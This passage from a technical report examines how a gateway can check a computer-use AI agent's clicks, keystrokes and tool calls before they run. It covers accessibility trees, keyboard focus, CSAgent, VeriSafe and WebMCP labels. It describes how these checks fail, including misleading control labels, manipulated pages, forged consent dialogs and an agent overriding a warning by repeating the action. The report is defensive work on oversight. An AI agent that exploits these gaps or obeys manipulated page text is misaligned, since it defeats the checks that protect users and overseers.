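Other studies have compared the kinds of input more directly. Enomoto and colleagues used 330 tasks on ServiceNow, a platform for office work. *A11y-Compressor* (Takeshita, Kawada and colleagues, 2026) used 358 tasks from the desktop benchmark OSWorld, and *DSAgentBench* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) introduced 275 data-science tasks for a Linux desktop. The table gives the share of tasks completed.

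| Study | Model | Screenshot | Tree | Both | HTML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enomoto and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 52.4% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| Enomoto and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | – | 46.4% | – | 27.6% |
| Takeshita and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-32B | 7.0% | 15.6% | – | – |
| Rahman and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.6% | – | 56.7% | – |
| Rahman and colleagues | OpenAI's computer-use agent | 8.1% | – | 6.6% | – |

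The accessibility tree usually helps, but not every model can use it, and more detail isn't always better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best with the full HTML, while the small open model gpt-oss-20b struggled with it and often tried to click elements that didn't exist. Takeshita and colleagues improved their result from 15.6% to 20.7% by cutting the tree to 22% of its length and separating dialogs from the background.

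The program that connects the model to the computer can matter as much as whether the model gets the accessibility tree or a screenshot. *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 135 administrative tasks in simulated hospital and insurance systems, and agents generally did better with the tree than with screenshots. But with screenshots alone, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 36.3% of the tasks through Anthropic's own computer-use tool and only about 15% through the researchers' standard program. The tree was also unusually good because its controls had stable identifiers intended for software testing, which real hospital systems typically don't expose.

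All of these models have newer successors, and developers of general agents increasingly rely on screenshots. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for six platforms that supports screenshots, trees or both. The main tests used only screenshots, because a tree may be incomplete or unavailable. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 68.5% of the tasks from screenshots, compared with 77.3% for people.

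These comparisons measure how many tasks were completed, not how accurate a gateway would be. An agent that misreads a node can notice the mistake and try another, but if a gateway misreads the node under "Send", the mistake may not show until the message has gone. Measuring a gateway's accuracy would require testing it on clicks with known targets and effects, then counting the harmful clicks it allowed and the harmless ones it stopped. The tests of the crop classifier did this for pixels, but the studies of trees haven't.

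### Missing names and missing nodes

A rule about a button named "Send" fails if the button has no name. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how common this problem is in two collections of Android screens with more than 17 million interface elements. In AndroidControl, from 2024, 57.27% of the elements that needed a text description had one, compared with 17.74% in Rico, from 2017. The collections differ in their choice of apps and in how researchers captured the screens, so these figures don't establish a trend.

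| Elements in AndroidControl that need a description | Share that have one |
|---|---|
| Buttons | 72.3% |
| Tappable icons and other graphics without text | 62.8% |
| Images | 58.4% |
| Text fields, checkboxes and other inputs | 27.2% |

The last row is a problem for the rule about Maria, because the gateway has to find the "To" field before it can read the address. Counting the grey hint text inside empty fields as a name raises the figure only to 31.0%. The table somewhat overstates the gaps, because some images are decorative and a screen reader can sometimes take a name from a neighbouring label. Still, 30% of the text-free icons that people tapped during their tasks had no description.

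A high rating doesn't help a gateway guess which apps are well labelled. In the 2017 collection, apps rated above 4.5 had descriptions for 17.6% of the elements that needed them, compared with 19.4% for apps rated below 3.5.

Websites have similar gaps. Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* reports an automated survey of a million home pages by the accessibility organisation WebAIM. Form labels were missing on 51% of the pages, links were empty on 46.3% and buttons were empty on 30.6%. A page with one nameless button counts the same as a page with fifty, so these figures don't show what share of controls lack names. Home pages may also differ from the checkout and account pages where a gateway has the most work to do.

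On desktops, whole windows can be missing from the tree. Nous Research's *Computer Use*, the manual for an open-source agent, reports sparse or empty trees in some Windows apps, older Linux programs, the Mac programs Logic and Final Cut, and some games. Windows also prevents an ordinary program from reading the tree of a window that runs with administrator rights. For such a window, the agent gets a normal screenshot but a tree with no elements, and its click returns success but does nothing. On the Mac, according to *ScaleCUA*, System Settings draws some controls in private layers that have no accessibility tree. This gap matters because System Settings is where a user grants programs access to the camera or the disk. *ScaleCUA* fills it by running a visual detector over the screenshot.

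Some web pages use a script to draw their controls on a blank area called a canvas. The hit test returns the same canvas element whether the click lands on empty space or on a drawn "Delete" button. *Region4Web* (2026), a method that uses the accessibility tree to divide pages into regions, gets weaker signals from such pages. Remote desktops cause the same problem for a whole machine. In twelve of the *OS-Omni* tasks, the agent operates an Android phone through a window on a desktop computer. The phone has its own accessibility tree, but a gateway that reads only the desktop's tree would find the window and none of the phone's buttons.

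If the accessibility tree returns an empty result, the gateway should treat it as "unknown" and go back to the pixels. Treating it as "nothing dangerous here" would make the gateway most permissive where it had the least information.

### Trees that hold too much

A long tree can be slow to read. When an agent used Tactile to schedule a meeting in Zoom, the tree grew to 468 elements once the date picker was open. Reading a tree took between 0.24 and 0.85 seconds during that task, far longer than the crop classifier's 14 milliseconds. A hit test avoids most of this delay because it fetches a single node, but checking a rule that also depends on the recipient means searching the rest of the dialog. Tactile shortens the list of elements before passing it to the agent, at the risk of dropping one that matters later.

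Takeshita and colleagues found that the flattened lists agents commonly receive included hidden elements and showed some controls twice under different roles. These lists also put a dialog on the same level as the page behind it. In one case, a privacy dialog covered a flight-booking form. The agent read the list, didn't recognize that the dialog was blocking the form, and tried to use the controls behind it. A gateway working from the same list could approve a click meant for the form when the click would actually land on the dialog. The tree can also lag behind the screen, so the gateway should read it as late as possible before the click.

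### Who wrote the label?

Even a complete, current tree can contain misleading names, because the application's developer or the page's author chooses them and accessibility interfaces don't check them against what the controls do. A button named "Cancel" can submit a form, for example. This will often be a careless mistake, such as copying a button without renaming it, but on the open web it may also be deliberate.

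Missing names are easier to count than wrong ones. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich searched AndroidControl for uninformative descriptions, such as "button" on a button or a single character, and found that they made up 1.95% of all descriptions. Their search would miss descriptions that read well but are wrong, which are more dangerous, so we can't infer from their count how common these are.

A gateway can compare the name in the tree with the text on the screen. In each row below, the button sends the message:

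| On the screen | Name in the tree | What the comparison gives the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| "Send" | "Send" | The labels agree, and they are right |
| "Send" | None | The screen supplies the missing name |
| "Send" | "Cancel" | A mismatch, so the gateway can stop the click |
| Paper plane | "Cancel" | A mismatch only if a vision model recognises the icon |
| "Cancel" | "Cancel" | The labels agree, and they are wrong |

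A control's visible label and its name in the accessibility tree don't have to be identical. A button that shows "Send" may have the longer name "Send message to Maria", which helps someone who can't see the rest of the window. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines require a control's name to contain its visible text, so a gateway can avoid false alarms by checking for that instead of an exact match. Sites that don't follow the guidelines will still cause some false alarms.

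The last row is the serious case because the same author controls the visible text and the name in the tree, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. A second vision model wouldn't help, because it would read "Cancel" too. Comparing the text with the name also doesn't help when a label is accurate but vague, such as "Continue" on a button that places an order.

The DOM sometimes shows what a click will do. In standard HTML, a button inside a form normally submits the form unless the button has another type, and the form contains the address that will receive the data. A gateway that reads these attributes can recognise a submit button whatever its label. But many web applications handle clicks in a script, and then the gateway may not be able to tell from the attributes what a click will do.

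Another of OpenAI's samples uses roles and labels that the developer wrote instead of the page's labels. The agent has to create a visitor badge for Mira. The driver gives the model a list of two controls, a text box labelled "Name" and a button labelled "Create badge". The model refers to a control by its entry in the list and never supplies coordinates. Before each action, a confirmation function checks the page's address and permits only typing "Mira" into the box or clicking the button.

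A misleading label on the page wouldn't change this list, but the developer has to write a list for every page and know in advance what each button does. The driver also finds the button by its identifier, `save`. If the page's author moved that identifier to a different button, the list would still show "Create badge" and the driver would click the wrong button.

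## What does a keystroke mean?

A gateway can at least look up what lies at the position of a click, but a key press comes with only the key. If the agent sends the text "Maria", the letters go wherever the keyboard focus is. That should be the recipient field, but it could be the subject line or another program. The same key can also do different things in different programs, or in the same program at different times.

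### Where the keys go

Keyboard focus is set at several levels. The operating system has one active window. If that window is a browser, it passes keys either to its own address bar or to the page, which tracks one focused element. A gateway can look up the focused element with `document.activeElement` in a web page or `GetFocusedElement` in Windows UI Automation. Checking only the page can mislead, because the page keeps its focused field even while another window is active. If the agent's driver sends keys through the operating system, a gateway that checks only the page could approve typing a name into the "To" field when the keys will actually go to a terminal.

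Focus can also move without any action by the agent, for example when a dialog opens. *WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 181 office tasks, most of which involve several Windows programs. Unstable window focus made one agent paste data back into the spreadsheet it had copied from. An input method editor, the software people use to write Chinese on a Latin keyboard, also intercepted typed keys and triggered shortcuts.

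### Enter in four programs

Suppose the agent types `rm report.pdf` and presses Enter. On Linux and macOS, this command deletes a file.

| Where the focus is | What Enter does | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Search box | Submits the search | The site receives an odd query |
| Chat window | Sends the message | A colleague receives an odd message |
| Multi-line editor | Starts a new line | None outside the document |
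| Terminal | Runs the command | The file is gone |

Knowing which program is open isn't always enough to tell what a keystroke will do. Many chat programs let the user choose whether Enter sends a message or starts a new line. In a recipient field, Enter often accepts the highlighted suggestion, so typing "Maria" and pressing Enter may pick a customer named Maria instead of a colleague with the same name. When the "Send" button has focus, pressing Enter or Space does the same as clicking it.

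Some programs also have modes. In the text editor Vim, which runs inside a terminal, the keys `dd` either write two letters or delete a line, depending on the mode. The window and the focused element are the same in both cases, so a gateway that reads only the focus can't tell which will happen.

### Data, commands and shortcuts

When the agent types data, such as a name or a sum of money, the gateway must determine which field receives it and what the field will then contain. The string alone isn't enough, because typing inserts text at the cursor or replaces whatever is selected. If an amount field holds 100 and the cursor is at the end, typing "50" makes it 10050.

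The application may also receive different text from what the agent sent. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) built a test application that records its input, and compared the record with the intended input. It found that in widely used tools for computer-use agents, "<" arrived as ">", accents went missing, and a command shell replaced the name of a variable with its value. Reading the field back after typing would reveal such changes, as long as nothing has acted on the text yet.

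Text becomes a command when a program interprets it, and then the gateway has to understand the command's language and the state it will act on:

- **Terminal:** `rm report.pdf` deletes whichever file of that name is in the current folder, and the string doesn't name the folder.
- **Address bar:** A web address can itself carry data to a site. OpenAI counts visiting an address that contains sensitive data as transmitting the data.
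- **Formula cell:** An initial "=" turns the text into a formula, and some spreadsheet formulas contact websites.
- **Browser console:** Code typed here runs inside the page, where it can act with the user's login.

Anthropic's *Browser use tool* has an action that runs JavaScript in the page, which is off by default because it increases what a manipulated page could make the model do. Leaving it off achieves little if the agent can open the console and type the same code. OpenAI wants a person to confirm console code every time, whereas for other code that the model enters into a tool, permission in the user's original request can be enough. (An agent can also run scripts without typing them, which is a separate problem.)

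A keyboard shortcut acts immediately, with no button label for the gateway to read. Ctrl+S saves the active document, and Ctrl+Enter sends the message in many mail programs. Delete removes a character in a text field, but in a file manager it removes the selected files. The gateway therefore needs a list of shortcuts for each application and information about what is selected. It should also read the whole call, because a single `key` action in Anthropic's *Computer use tool* can repeat a key up to 100 times.

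Some web applications use single letters as shortcuts, so whether a letter is treated as data or as a command depends only on where the focus is. W3C's accessibility guidance *Understanding SC 2.1.4 Character Key Shortcuts (Level A)* warns that some speech-recognition programs turn a spoken word into a series of key presses, which act as commands if the focus is in the wrong place. An older W3C page gives an example from Gmail's main window. If the microphone picks up "Hey Kim", the "y" archives a message, the "k" moves down one conversation and the "m" mutes one. An agent that typed "Maria" there would mute a conversation with the first letter.

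A site that follows the accessibility guidelines lets users turn such shortcuts off or add a key such as Ctrl to them, or makes each shortcut work only when its control has focus. If a site lets users turn the shortcuts off, whoever sets up the agent should do so first.

### When typing is itself the effect

Typing can have effects outside the screen before the agent presses Enter or clicks "Send", so a gateway that waits for either can act too late. In a shared document, colleagues can read the words as they appear, and deleting them afterwards doesn't undo that. A live search box sends partial queries while the agent is still typing. A mail program that autosaves drafts copies them to its server, which matters less because the provider stores the user's mail anyway. On any web page, an event handler can send a field's contents after each keystroke, and a screenshot won't show whether it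 does.

The effect of typing also depends on how the driver enters the text. Playwright's *Forms* documents a browser automation tool that fills in the whole text at once by default but can also type one character at a time, which helps to trigger handlers that respond to keys. A live search might send one query if the text is filled in at once, but one per letter if it is typed character by character.

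OpenAI tells developers to treat typing sensitive data into a form as transmission, so the agent has to ask before it types. Sensitive data includes passwords, one-time codes, financial and medical information, and contact details. This is an exception to OpenAI's general advice to ask as late as possible. Google's suggested instructions, however, have the agent enter everything first and ask just before the final click. If the agent is transferring money, the recipient's bank details are already on the page when it asks.

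OpenAI's rule is safer on a page someone else wrote, because refusing the final click can't retrieve data the page has already sent. It also causes more pauses. Taken literally, it covers Maria's email address, which is contact information. OpenAI lets the agent skip the question if the user gave narrow, specific consent in the original request, and "email this week's report to Maria" presumably covers the address. But the gateway still has to recognise sensitive data in a string, which is easy for a card number and much harder for a sentence about someone's illness.

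### How the tool call hides or reveals the final step

Google's older models have an action called `type_text_at`, which takes a position, a text and an optional flag, `press_enter`. By default, one call clears the field at that position, types the text and presses Enter. The gateway can use the position to look up the field. But because the call both enters the text and submits it, a gateway that lets it through unchanged can't show a person the finished message before it is sent. The gateway could instead set `press_enter` to false, let the text appear and then judge Enter as a separate action.

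The gateway also needs to know how the driver reads the call. Google's documentation gives `press_enter` a default of true, while its sample program treats a missing flag as false. If the gateway followed one and the driver followed the other, the gateway would either expect an Enter that the driver never presses or miss one that it does.

In Google's newer `type` action, `press_enter` is off by default, which separates typing from submitting. But `type` doesn't specify a position, so the gateway has to find the focused field itself. The sample program also uses the Mac select-all shortcut and deletes the field's contents before typing, although the call has no argument for this. If an agent on a Mac tried to add "Best regards" to a finished message, the program would replace the message with those two words.

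Anthropic's `form_input` sets the value of a named element directly, regardless of which element has focus. Playwright's *Keyboard & Mouse* describes an action that presses a key without specifying a target, even when the key is Enter and submits a form.

| Action | How the call identifies the field | Enter |
|---|---|---|
| Google's `type_text_at` | Position | Included by default |
| Google's `type` | Not at all | Only on request |
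| Anthropic's `type` | Not at all | Separate `key` action |
| Anthropic's `form_input` | Reference to the element | None |
| Playwright's `browser_type` | Reference or selector | Only on request |
| Playwright's `browser_press_key` | Not at all | Can be the key itself |

Batches add a timing problem. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model returns a click at (405, 157) and the text "penguin" in a single call. If the gateway checks both actions before running either, it can only read which field had focus before the click. It has to either predict which field the click will focus or run the click before checking the typing.

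If developers have a person confirm consequential actions, Anthropic advises them to make that check before each action in a batch. Anthropic's driver also stops the batch when an action fails, but it counts a click in the wrong field as a success and goes on to type the text. Clicking in the wrong place and then typing seems to be a common error. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026), which sorts the mistakes of 12 agents into 11 types, notes that wrong text usually comes with a positioning error that puts it in the wrong place.

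### Forcing the focus and filtering the keys

One of OpenAI's samples combines three defences. The agent has to write the note "Dispatch #1042: ready for pickup" in a text editor on an isolated Linux desktop. Before every action, the driver focuses the editor, regardless of where the focus was. It refuses all input except this exact note, Select All and Save. Afterwards, the program reads the saved file to check the result.

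The sample is safe partly because the file holds nothing of value. In a real document, the same inputs would replace the whole text with one line and save the change. The allow-list permits each input, but the harm comes from combining them. Forcing the focus sends the keys to the right program but doesn't check which file is open there.

Forcing the focus also works badly when a task involves several fields or programs, because the right target changes from step to step. A more flexible gateway reads the focused element before each key and compares it with the field the agent means to use. This detects when the focus has moved to another window, unless it moves between the check and the keystroke. It also misses cases where the agent is in the right kind of field but in the wrong place. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) describes phone agents that read a text message and then wrote to its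 sender, when the task was to start a new conversation with someone else. The focus was correctly in a message box, so a gateway would also have had to read the name at the top of the conversation to catch the mistake.

Allow-lists of strings suit fixed tasks like the note, or the badge form that accepts only "Mira". They don't suit messages to a colleague, because nobody can list in advance every sentence an agent might write. Lists of shortcuts are more practical, since a gateway can permit Ctrl+C and pause at Ctrl+Enter, but each list is valid for only one application and its current settings. A blunter option is to let the agent click in a program but not type there.

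A string can also contain line breaks, which many programs treat as Enter. The gateway can split the string at each break, type the first part, and then judge the Enter separately with the text already in place. In a terminal, this lets it stop each command before it runs. In an editor, where line breaks are harmless, the gateway should let them through, or a 20-paragraph letter would cause 20 pauses. Splitting doesn't help with live search, single-letter shortcuts or a form that submits itself after the last digit of a code.

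Password fields are easier to recognise, because browsers and accessibility interfaces mark them. A gateway can refuse to let the agent type there and hand the step to a person, or fill in the password itself so that the model never sees it. If the model has to log in itself, Anthropic's guide suggests putting the login details in the prompt, but warns that this raises the risk from malicious instructions on a page. The password then passes through the gateway as ordinary text in a `type` call. A logging function in the same guide records every action's parameters, so it would log the password unless the developer removed it first.

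The mark doesn't cover every secret. API keys and one-time codes often go into ordinary text fields, and a terminal that asks for a password has no password field. On many sites, a "show password" button turns the field into a normal text field, so a gateway that checks the type only when the agent starts typing may not recognize it as a password field.

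## Can the application declare what an action does?

A gateway that relies on the screen, the accessibility tree or the keyboard focus still has to guess what a program will do with an input. The program's own code determines this, so a gateway could get the answer from the code. Some methods require no work from the program's developer, as long as the source code is available. Others require a few extra lines of code, and the most exact ones require the developer to provide named operations that an agent can call instead of clicking.

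### Rules from the source code

Gong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*, describe CSAgent, which derives rules for an Android app from its source code. The preparation takes place before any agent runs:

1. A text search finds the files that deal with the app's screens.
2. A language model picks out the event handlers in those files and records which control each one belongs to, using the control's class and identifier.
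3. A static analysis tool, which examines code without running it, builds a call graph for each handler. The graph shows which functions the handler calls, which functions those call, and so on.
4. A language model rates each function that a user can trigger as normal, conditional or dangerous.
5. For each conditional function, the model predicts the reasons a user might have for it and writes a policy for each reason.

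The call graph is included because a handler's own code may show little of what the action does. The handler for "Send" might contain only a call to another function, with the request to the mail server three calls further on.

The policies are sorted by the reason for calling a function, so one function can have several. An agent clearing out temporary files may delete only old files in designated folders, while an agent deleting a particular file for the user may do so only if the request named that file. A new email may go only to recipients the user gave explicitly, while an automatic reply must not contain sensitive information.

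When the agent clicks, CSAgent finds the control at those coordinates in the accessibility tree and uses its identifiers to look up the function. A language model has already matched the user's request to one of the predicted reasons. CSAgent then checks the current values against the rules in the matching policy and lets the function run only if every rule holds. Otherwise, it asks the user or sends the agent a hint about what was wrong. A dangerous function, such as resetting the system, needs special handling, such as the user's confirmation.

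CSAgent has to get the recipient's address from somewhere other than the click, such as its record of the agent's earlier actions. The accuracy of that record depends on how accurately the gateway identifies what the agent typed and where.

Gong and colleagues write the policies in advance because a model that writes them during a task produces inconsistent ones. When they had a model generate policies for the same functions several times, the similarity between versions averaged only 0.76 out of 1, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. A stored policy is the same for every user, and a person can read and correct it.

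### How well CSAgent works

On the apps Gong and colleagues tested, CSAgent found 1.93 times as many controls as AutoDroid, which explores an app by operating it, and 4.12 times as many as UI-CTX, which relies on static analysis. These ratios don't show what share of all controls CSAgent found. It also missed some that the other tools found, though Gong and colleagues report that most of those had no real effect, such as controls that only open a menu.

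The headline result is that CSAgent blocked 99.36% of unwanted actions and added 6.83% to the time per task. Both are averages over three quite different benchmarks:

| Benchmark | How the agent acts | Unwanted actions that got through | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Calls to declared tools | 1.97% | 48.46% |
| AgentBench | Typed commands | 0.11% | Under 5% |
| AndroidWorld | Taps and typing on a phone | 1.21% | Under 5% |

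The 99.36% comes from a geometric mean, which gives the very low figure for typed commands a lot of influence. An ordinary average would put the share that got through at 1.10% instead of 0.64%. The last row is the relevant one for a gateway that handles clicks, and it is still a good result. The number of phone tasks the agent completed also fell by less than 5%, so CSAgent can't have stopped many correct runs.

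However, the phone test was probably easier than real use, because Gong and colleagues built it by pairing users' requests with actions that didn't fit them. If a user asks for the weather and the agent deletes a contact, the mismatch is clear from the function alone. If the agent sends the report to the wrong Maria, both the function and its purpose fit the request, and a gateway has to compare two addresses to detect the error.

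Gong and colleagues also prove that CSAgent never executes an unsafe operation, but the proof counts a conditional operation as safe when it satisfies its policy. If the model omitted a rule about mailing lists, the theorem would still hold even though the message went to all staff. They accept that complete policies are unrealistic and propose using logs and users' reports to correct them.

The larger obstacle is that their method needs the app's source code. It suits open-source Android apps, and they name this requirement as a possible hurdle to adoption. If a web page sends all clicks through one handler, linking "Send" to that handler would link it to everything "Discard" can do as well. They also assume that the app is trustworthy, which is reasonable for a well-known mail program but not for an arbitrary website.

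### A few lines from the developer

An app's developer can declare information about its actions that static analysis would otherwise have to reconstruct. Lee, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification*, built VeriSafe Agent around a small library that lets developers do this. The developer lists the relevant facts about the app in groups, such as the name of a restaurant or the time of a booking, and marks where in the code each fact changes. Lee, Im and colleagues estimate that each group takes 5 to 10 lines of code.

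At the start of a task, a language model translates the user's request into logical rules over these facts. Their example is a request to reserve restaurant R before 7 pm:

RestaurantInfo(name = "R") ∧ ReserveInfo(date = Today, time < 19:00, available = True) → Reserve

Each term on the left is a predicate, a condition that is true or false of the app's current state. The agent may make the reservation only when all of them are true. To catch mistakes in the translation, a second model turns the rules back into ordinary language and a third compares the result with the request.

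The library wraps the app's event handlers. When the agent taps a button, the wrapper runs first, reads the fields and reports the state that the tap would produce. The original handler runs only if the check succeeds. In the mail program, this check, unlike one made by a gateway outside the program, would run after the hit test and before the message is sent, with access to the full address.

Lee, Im and colleagues tested the system on 300 requests in 18 apps. The recorded actions matched the request in half the cases, and in the rest the researchers had changed a detail of the request so that the actions no longer matched.

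| Version | Accuracy | Errors in 300 cases |
|---|---|---|
| No stored examples | 94.3% | 17 |
| With a stored list of suitable predicates for each request | 98.33% | 5 |

The five errors in the better version were four false alarms and one miss. Each case is a whole task, so the 2.7% false-alarm rate doesn't build up with every step as it did for the crop classifier. A language model that judged each action before it happened did much worse, raising a false alarm in 60% of the correct runs on the longest tasks.

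The agent also learned from the explanations that came with refusals. It completed 10 of 25 difficult tasks without the checker and 23 with the better version of it.

The apps were commercial products without public code, so the researchers annotated the screens by hand. The figures are therefore evidence of what good annotations can achieve, but not that developers will write them.

Two of VeriSafe's design choices could also cause problems in a gateway. First, it treats two strings as equal when their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This is sensible for "Jan 01" and "January 1st", but email addresses need an exact match, and two customers' addresses could easily be that similar. Second, it enforces a full rule only when the agent itself flags an action as critical. For other actions it only gives a warning, which the agent can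 override by repeating the action. An agent that clicks "Send" believing that this saves a draft wouldn't flag the action.

### The visitor badge

Whoever connects an agent to an application can also name the operations, without changing the application's code. In the visitor-badge sample in OpenAI's guide, the driver exposes `read_page`, `type` and `click`. The confirmation function allows only "Mira" in the name field and a click on "Create badge". It receives each operation's name and arguments, so it doesn't need a model to interpret a picture.

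Still, it checks each operation separately. It allows the click on "Create badge" whether or not the name is already in the field, so the agent could create a badge with no name. The sample would detect this only at the end, when it compares the finished badge with "Badge ready: Mira". That is soon enough for a badge, but an email would already have been sent. A single operation, `create_badge(name)`, would prevent the problem because the agent couldn't call it without supplying the name.

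OpenAI lets developers use their own versions of such operations instead of its computer tool, and tells them to apply permissions inside the function or server that carries out the operation. OpenAI also has a stricter interface called Decisions, where the developer lists every permitted action with all its arguments filled in and the model only picks one. A support program might offer `route_billing`, `route_technical` and `review`. The model can't fill in an argument wrongly, but it also can't write an email through this interface.

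### What the platforms let an application declare

Integrators have to repeat this work for each application, and a change to the page can break it. Several platforms let the application's own developer declare its operations once, for any agent. Each declared operation has a name and typed arguments, as in `send_message(recipient, text)`. This report calls such an operation an application-level intent.

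Apple and Google both let apps declare actions to their phone operating systems. Apple introduced App Intents in 2022, and Gong and colleagues cite its use with Siri and Apple Intelligence as an example of control through declared functions. An app defines an action with typed parameters and the code that performs it, which can ask the user to confirm before continuing. Google's AppFunctions, which arrived with Android 16 in 2025, lets an app offer functions with typed parameters and a description to assistants that hold a special permission. In both systems the app's developer writes the description, so the operating system can control who calls an operation more easily than it can guarantee what the operation does.

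WebMCP would do the same for websites. A page registers a tool with a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for its arguments, and an agent in the browser can call the tool. Google Chrome (2026) lets developers write the tool in JavaScript or annotate an existing HTML form, which is much less work.

In late 2026 WebMCP is still an experiment. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's draft, *WebMCP*, states that it isn't on the path to becoming a W3C standard. Chrome's trial runs from version 149 to 156, according to freshman.tech's tutorial for web developers, *WebMCP* (2026). Microsoft's *WebMCP*, the sign-up page for a trial in the Edge browser, gave 17 November 2026 as the expiry date.

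The Model Context Protocol is more established. Its servers offer tools to agents outside the browser as well, and since March 2025 they have been able to attach labels about a tool's behaviour. Both standards now have such labels, but they ask different questions:

| Question about the tool | Model Context Protocol | WebMCP |
|---|---|---|
| Does it only read? | `readOnlyHint` (default: no) | `readOnlyHint` (default: no) |
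| Does it destroy or overwrite something? | `destructiveHint` (default: yes) | – |
| Is it high-stakes or hard to reverse? | – | `consequentialHint` |
| Is it safe to repeat the same call? | `idempotentHint` (default: no) | – |
| Does it deal with the outside world? | `openWorldHint` (default: yes) | – |
| Can its output contain untrusted content? | – | `untrustedContentHint` |

Sending a message destroys nothing, and the Model Context Protocol advises servers to set `destructiveHint` to false for operations that only add something. A mail server could therefore accurately label `send_message` as non-destructive, and a gateway that paused only at destructive tools would let a message go to all staff. The gateway would have to consider `openWorldHint` as well.

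WebMCP's `consequentialHint` fits this case better. Google Chrome's security guidance for tools (2026) recommends it for actions such as booking travel or transferring money, so that the agent or the browser can ask for confirmation first. The group behind WebMCP had trouble finding the right word for the label. At the meeting recorded in W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), one member gave drafting an email as an example of a reversible action and sending it as an irreversible one. The same member then asked about a calendar entry that invites other people, and suggested a label for actions that others would notice. Another wanted to put such details in the tool's description, where a model could read them. The reply was that a browser should be able to apply a fixed rule to the labels even when it doesn't trust the model much, so they weren't meant for the model.

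A WebMCP page can also ask the user directly with the `requestUserInteraction` function. The page shows its own dialog during the operation, and the agent receives only the final result. A shop can use this to show its usual checkout page. But a gateway can't treat the user's reported answer as proof of consent, since the page writes the dialog and reports the answer. agent-browser, a browser automation tool, warns its users against accepting a page's claims about consent, and treats every name, description and label from a page as untrusted.

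### When may a gateway believe the label?

A server can mislabel its tools, so Model Context Protocol requires the agent's software to distrust a server's labels unless it has another reason to trust that server. During the original discussion, one reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that software should ignore such untrusted labels altogether.

A gateway can let labels from unknown sites make it stricter but never more lenient. If an unknown site marks a tool as consequential, the gateway can pause, and the worst result is an unnecessary question. If the site marks the tool as read-only, skipping the question could cause harm. Search Engine Journal reports similar advice from Chrome that agents should treat a tool as able to change things unless its label says otherwise, but this doesn't settle whether to believe the label.

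Labels from a company's own servers deserve more weight, since the company can inspect the code. Few products make this distinction, and most agent software trusts any server the user installs. As of March 2026, none showed users the labels in its approval prompts.

### Buttons drawn by the operating system

In *User-Driven Access Control* (2012), Roesner, Kohno and colleagues proposed a way to determine what a click does without relying on the application's honesty. An app that needs the camera leaves a space on the screen, where the operating system draws a camera button. The system prevents anything from covering or disguising the button. When the user clicks it, the app gets access to the camera and nothing else.

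For such a button, a gateway could reliably answer two of the questions about a click: which control receives it and what that control does. The app can't label the button "Cancel" or attach a different handler to it.

The scheme was designed for people, though, and treats a click as the user's permission. If an agent clicks, the click still identifies exactly what will happen but no longer shows that the user wants it. The system could accept only clicks from a physical mouse, but then the person would have to do that step. The scheme also works best for things the operating system controls, such as the camera, the location or the clipboard. "Send" in a web mail program acts on a remote server, so the mail provider would have to draw the trusted button.

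*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 proposals for letting users set an agent's permissions and compared them with five commercial agents. It found large gaps in usability, transparency and user control, particularly between the research proposals and the products.

### "Send" as a named operation

Suppose the mail program declares `send_message(recipient, text)`. Instead of clicking at (648, 108), the agent calls:

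```
send_message(
    recipient = "maria@company.example",
    text = "Hi Maria, the figures for this week are final."
)
```

The gateway no longer has to convert coordinates, run a hit test or find the keyboard focus. It also gets the recipient and the text together with the send action. If it pauses the call, a person can read the text and see who will receive it.

These arguments also differ from the agent's explanation of what it is doing, because the mail program acts on the arguments. If the agent means one Maria but passes the other's address, the gateway still has the address the message will go to.

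Many policies that made no sense for a click now take a line or two:

| Policy | What the gateway needs |
|---|---|
| Send only to maria@company.example | The recipient |
| Ask a person before a message leaves the company | The recipient's domain |
| Never write to a mailing list | The recipient and the company's directory |
| Never send a card number | The text |
| Send at most one message per task | A count of earlier calls |
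| Ask before sending anything once the agent has opened the salary folder | A record of earlier calls |
| Attach only this week's report | An attachment argument, which this operation lacks |

The first policy stops both the message to the customer and the message to all staff. The last one depends on which arguments the developer chose. If the action takes only a recipient and a text, the agent can't use it to send the report and would have to go back to clicking "Send". An attachment argument would have to include a date or version number, since the file name alone may not identify the week.

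The policy about the salary folder concerns a combination of steps. Reading the folder may be fine, and so may writing to a customer, but an agent that does both could disclose salaries. Model Context Protocol similarly notes that the risk of searching emails depends on which other tools the agent has. Labels on a single tool can't express the risk of a combination, but a gateway that records named operations can check for one.

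Policies can also refer to the things an application manages. *AC4A* (2026) lets a user write "grant access to calendar for July" and turns this into a permission within the calendar's hierarchy of years and months. Permission for 2026 covers every month of that year, so removing the permission for July has no effect if the user has also granted access to the whole year. If an agent requests access it doesn't have, the system shows which permission is missing.

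None of this establishes that the user wanted the message sent. "Email Maria" doesn't contain an address, so someone or something still has to decide which Maria the user meant. The named operation makes that decision visible before the message is sent.

### Few applications declare their operations

These advantages apply only where an application offers operations, and most software doesn't. *Surfer 2* (2025) describes agents that have to work through the screen because the programs they use have neither a programming interface nor a Model Context Protocol server. Old accounting programs are unlikely to gain either.

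Websites have barely begun to adopt WebMCP. A July 2026 survey by Spronta found almost no use of it outside demonstrations, according to Lumar, a company that checks whether websites are ready for agents. Lumar lists Expedia, Booking.com and Shopify as having announced support. Browser makers disagree about WebMCP. W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026), the record of an architectural review, lists Mozilla as interested and WebKit, which makes the engine in Apple's Safari, as opposed.

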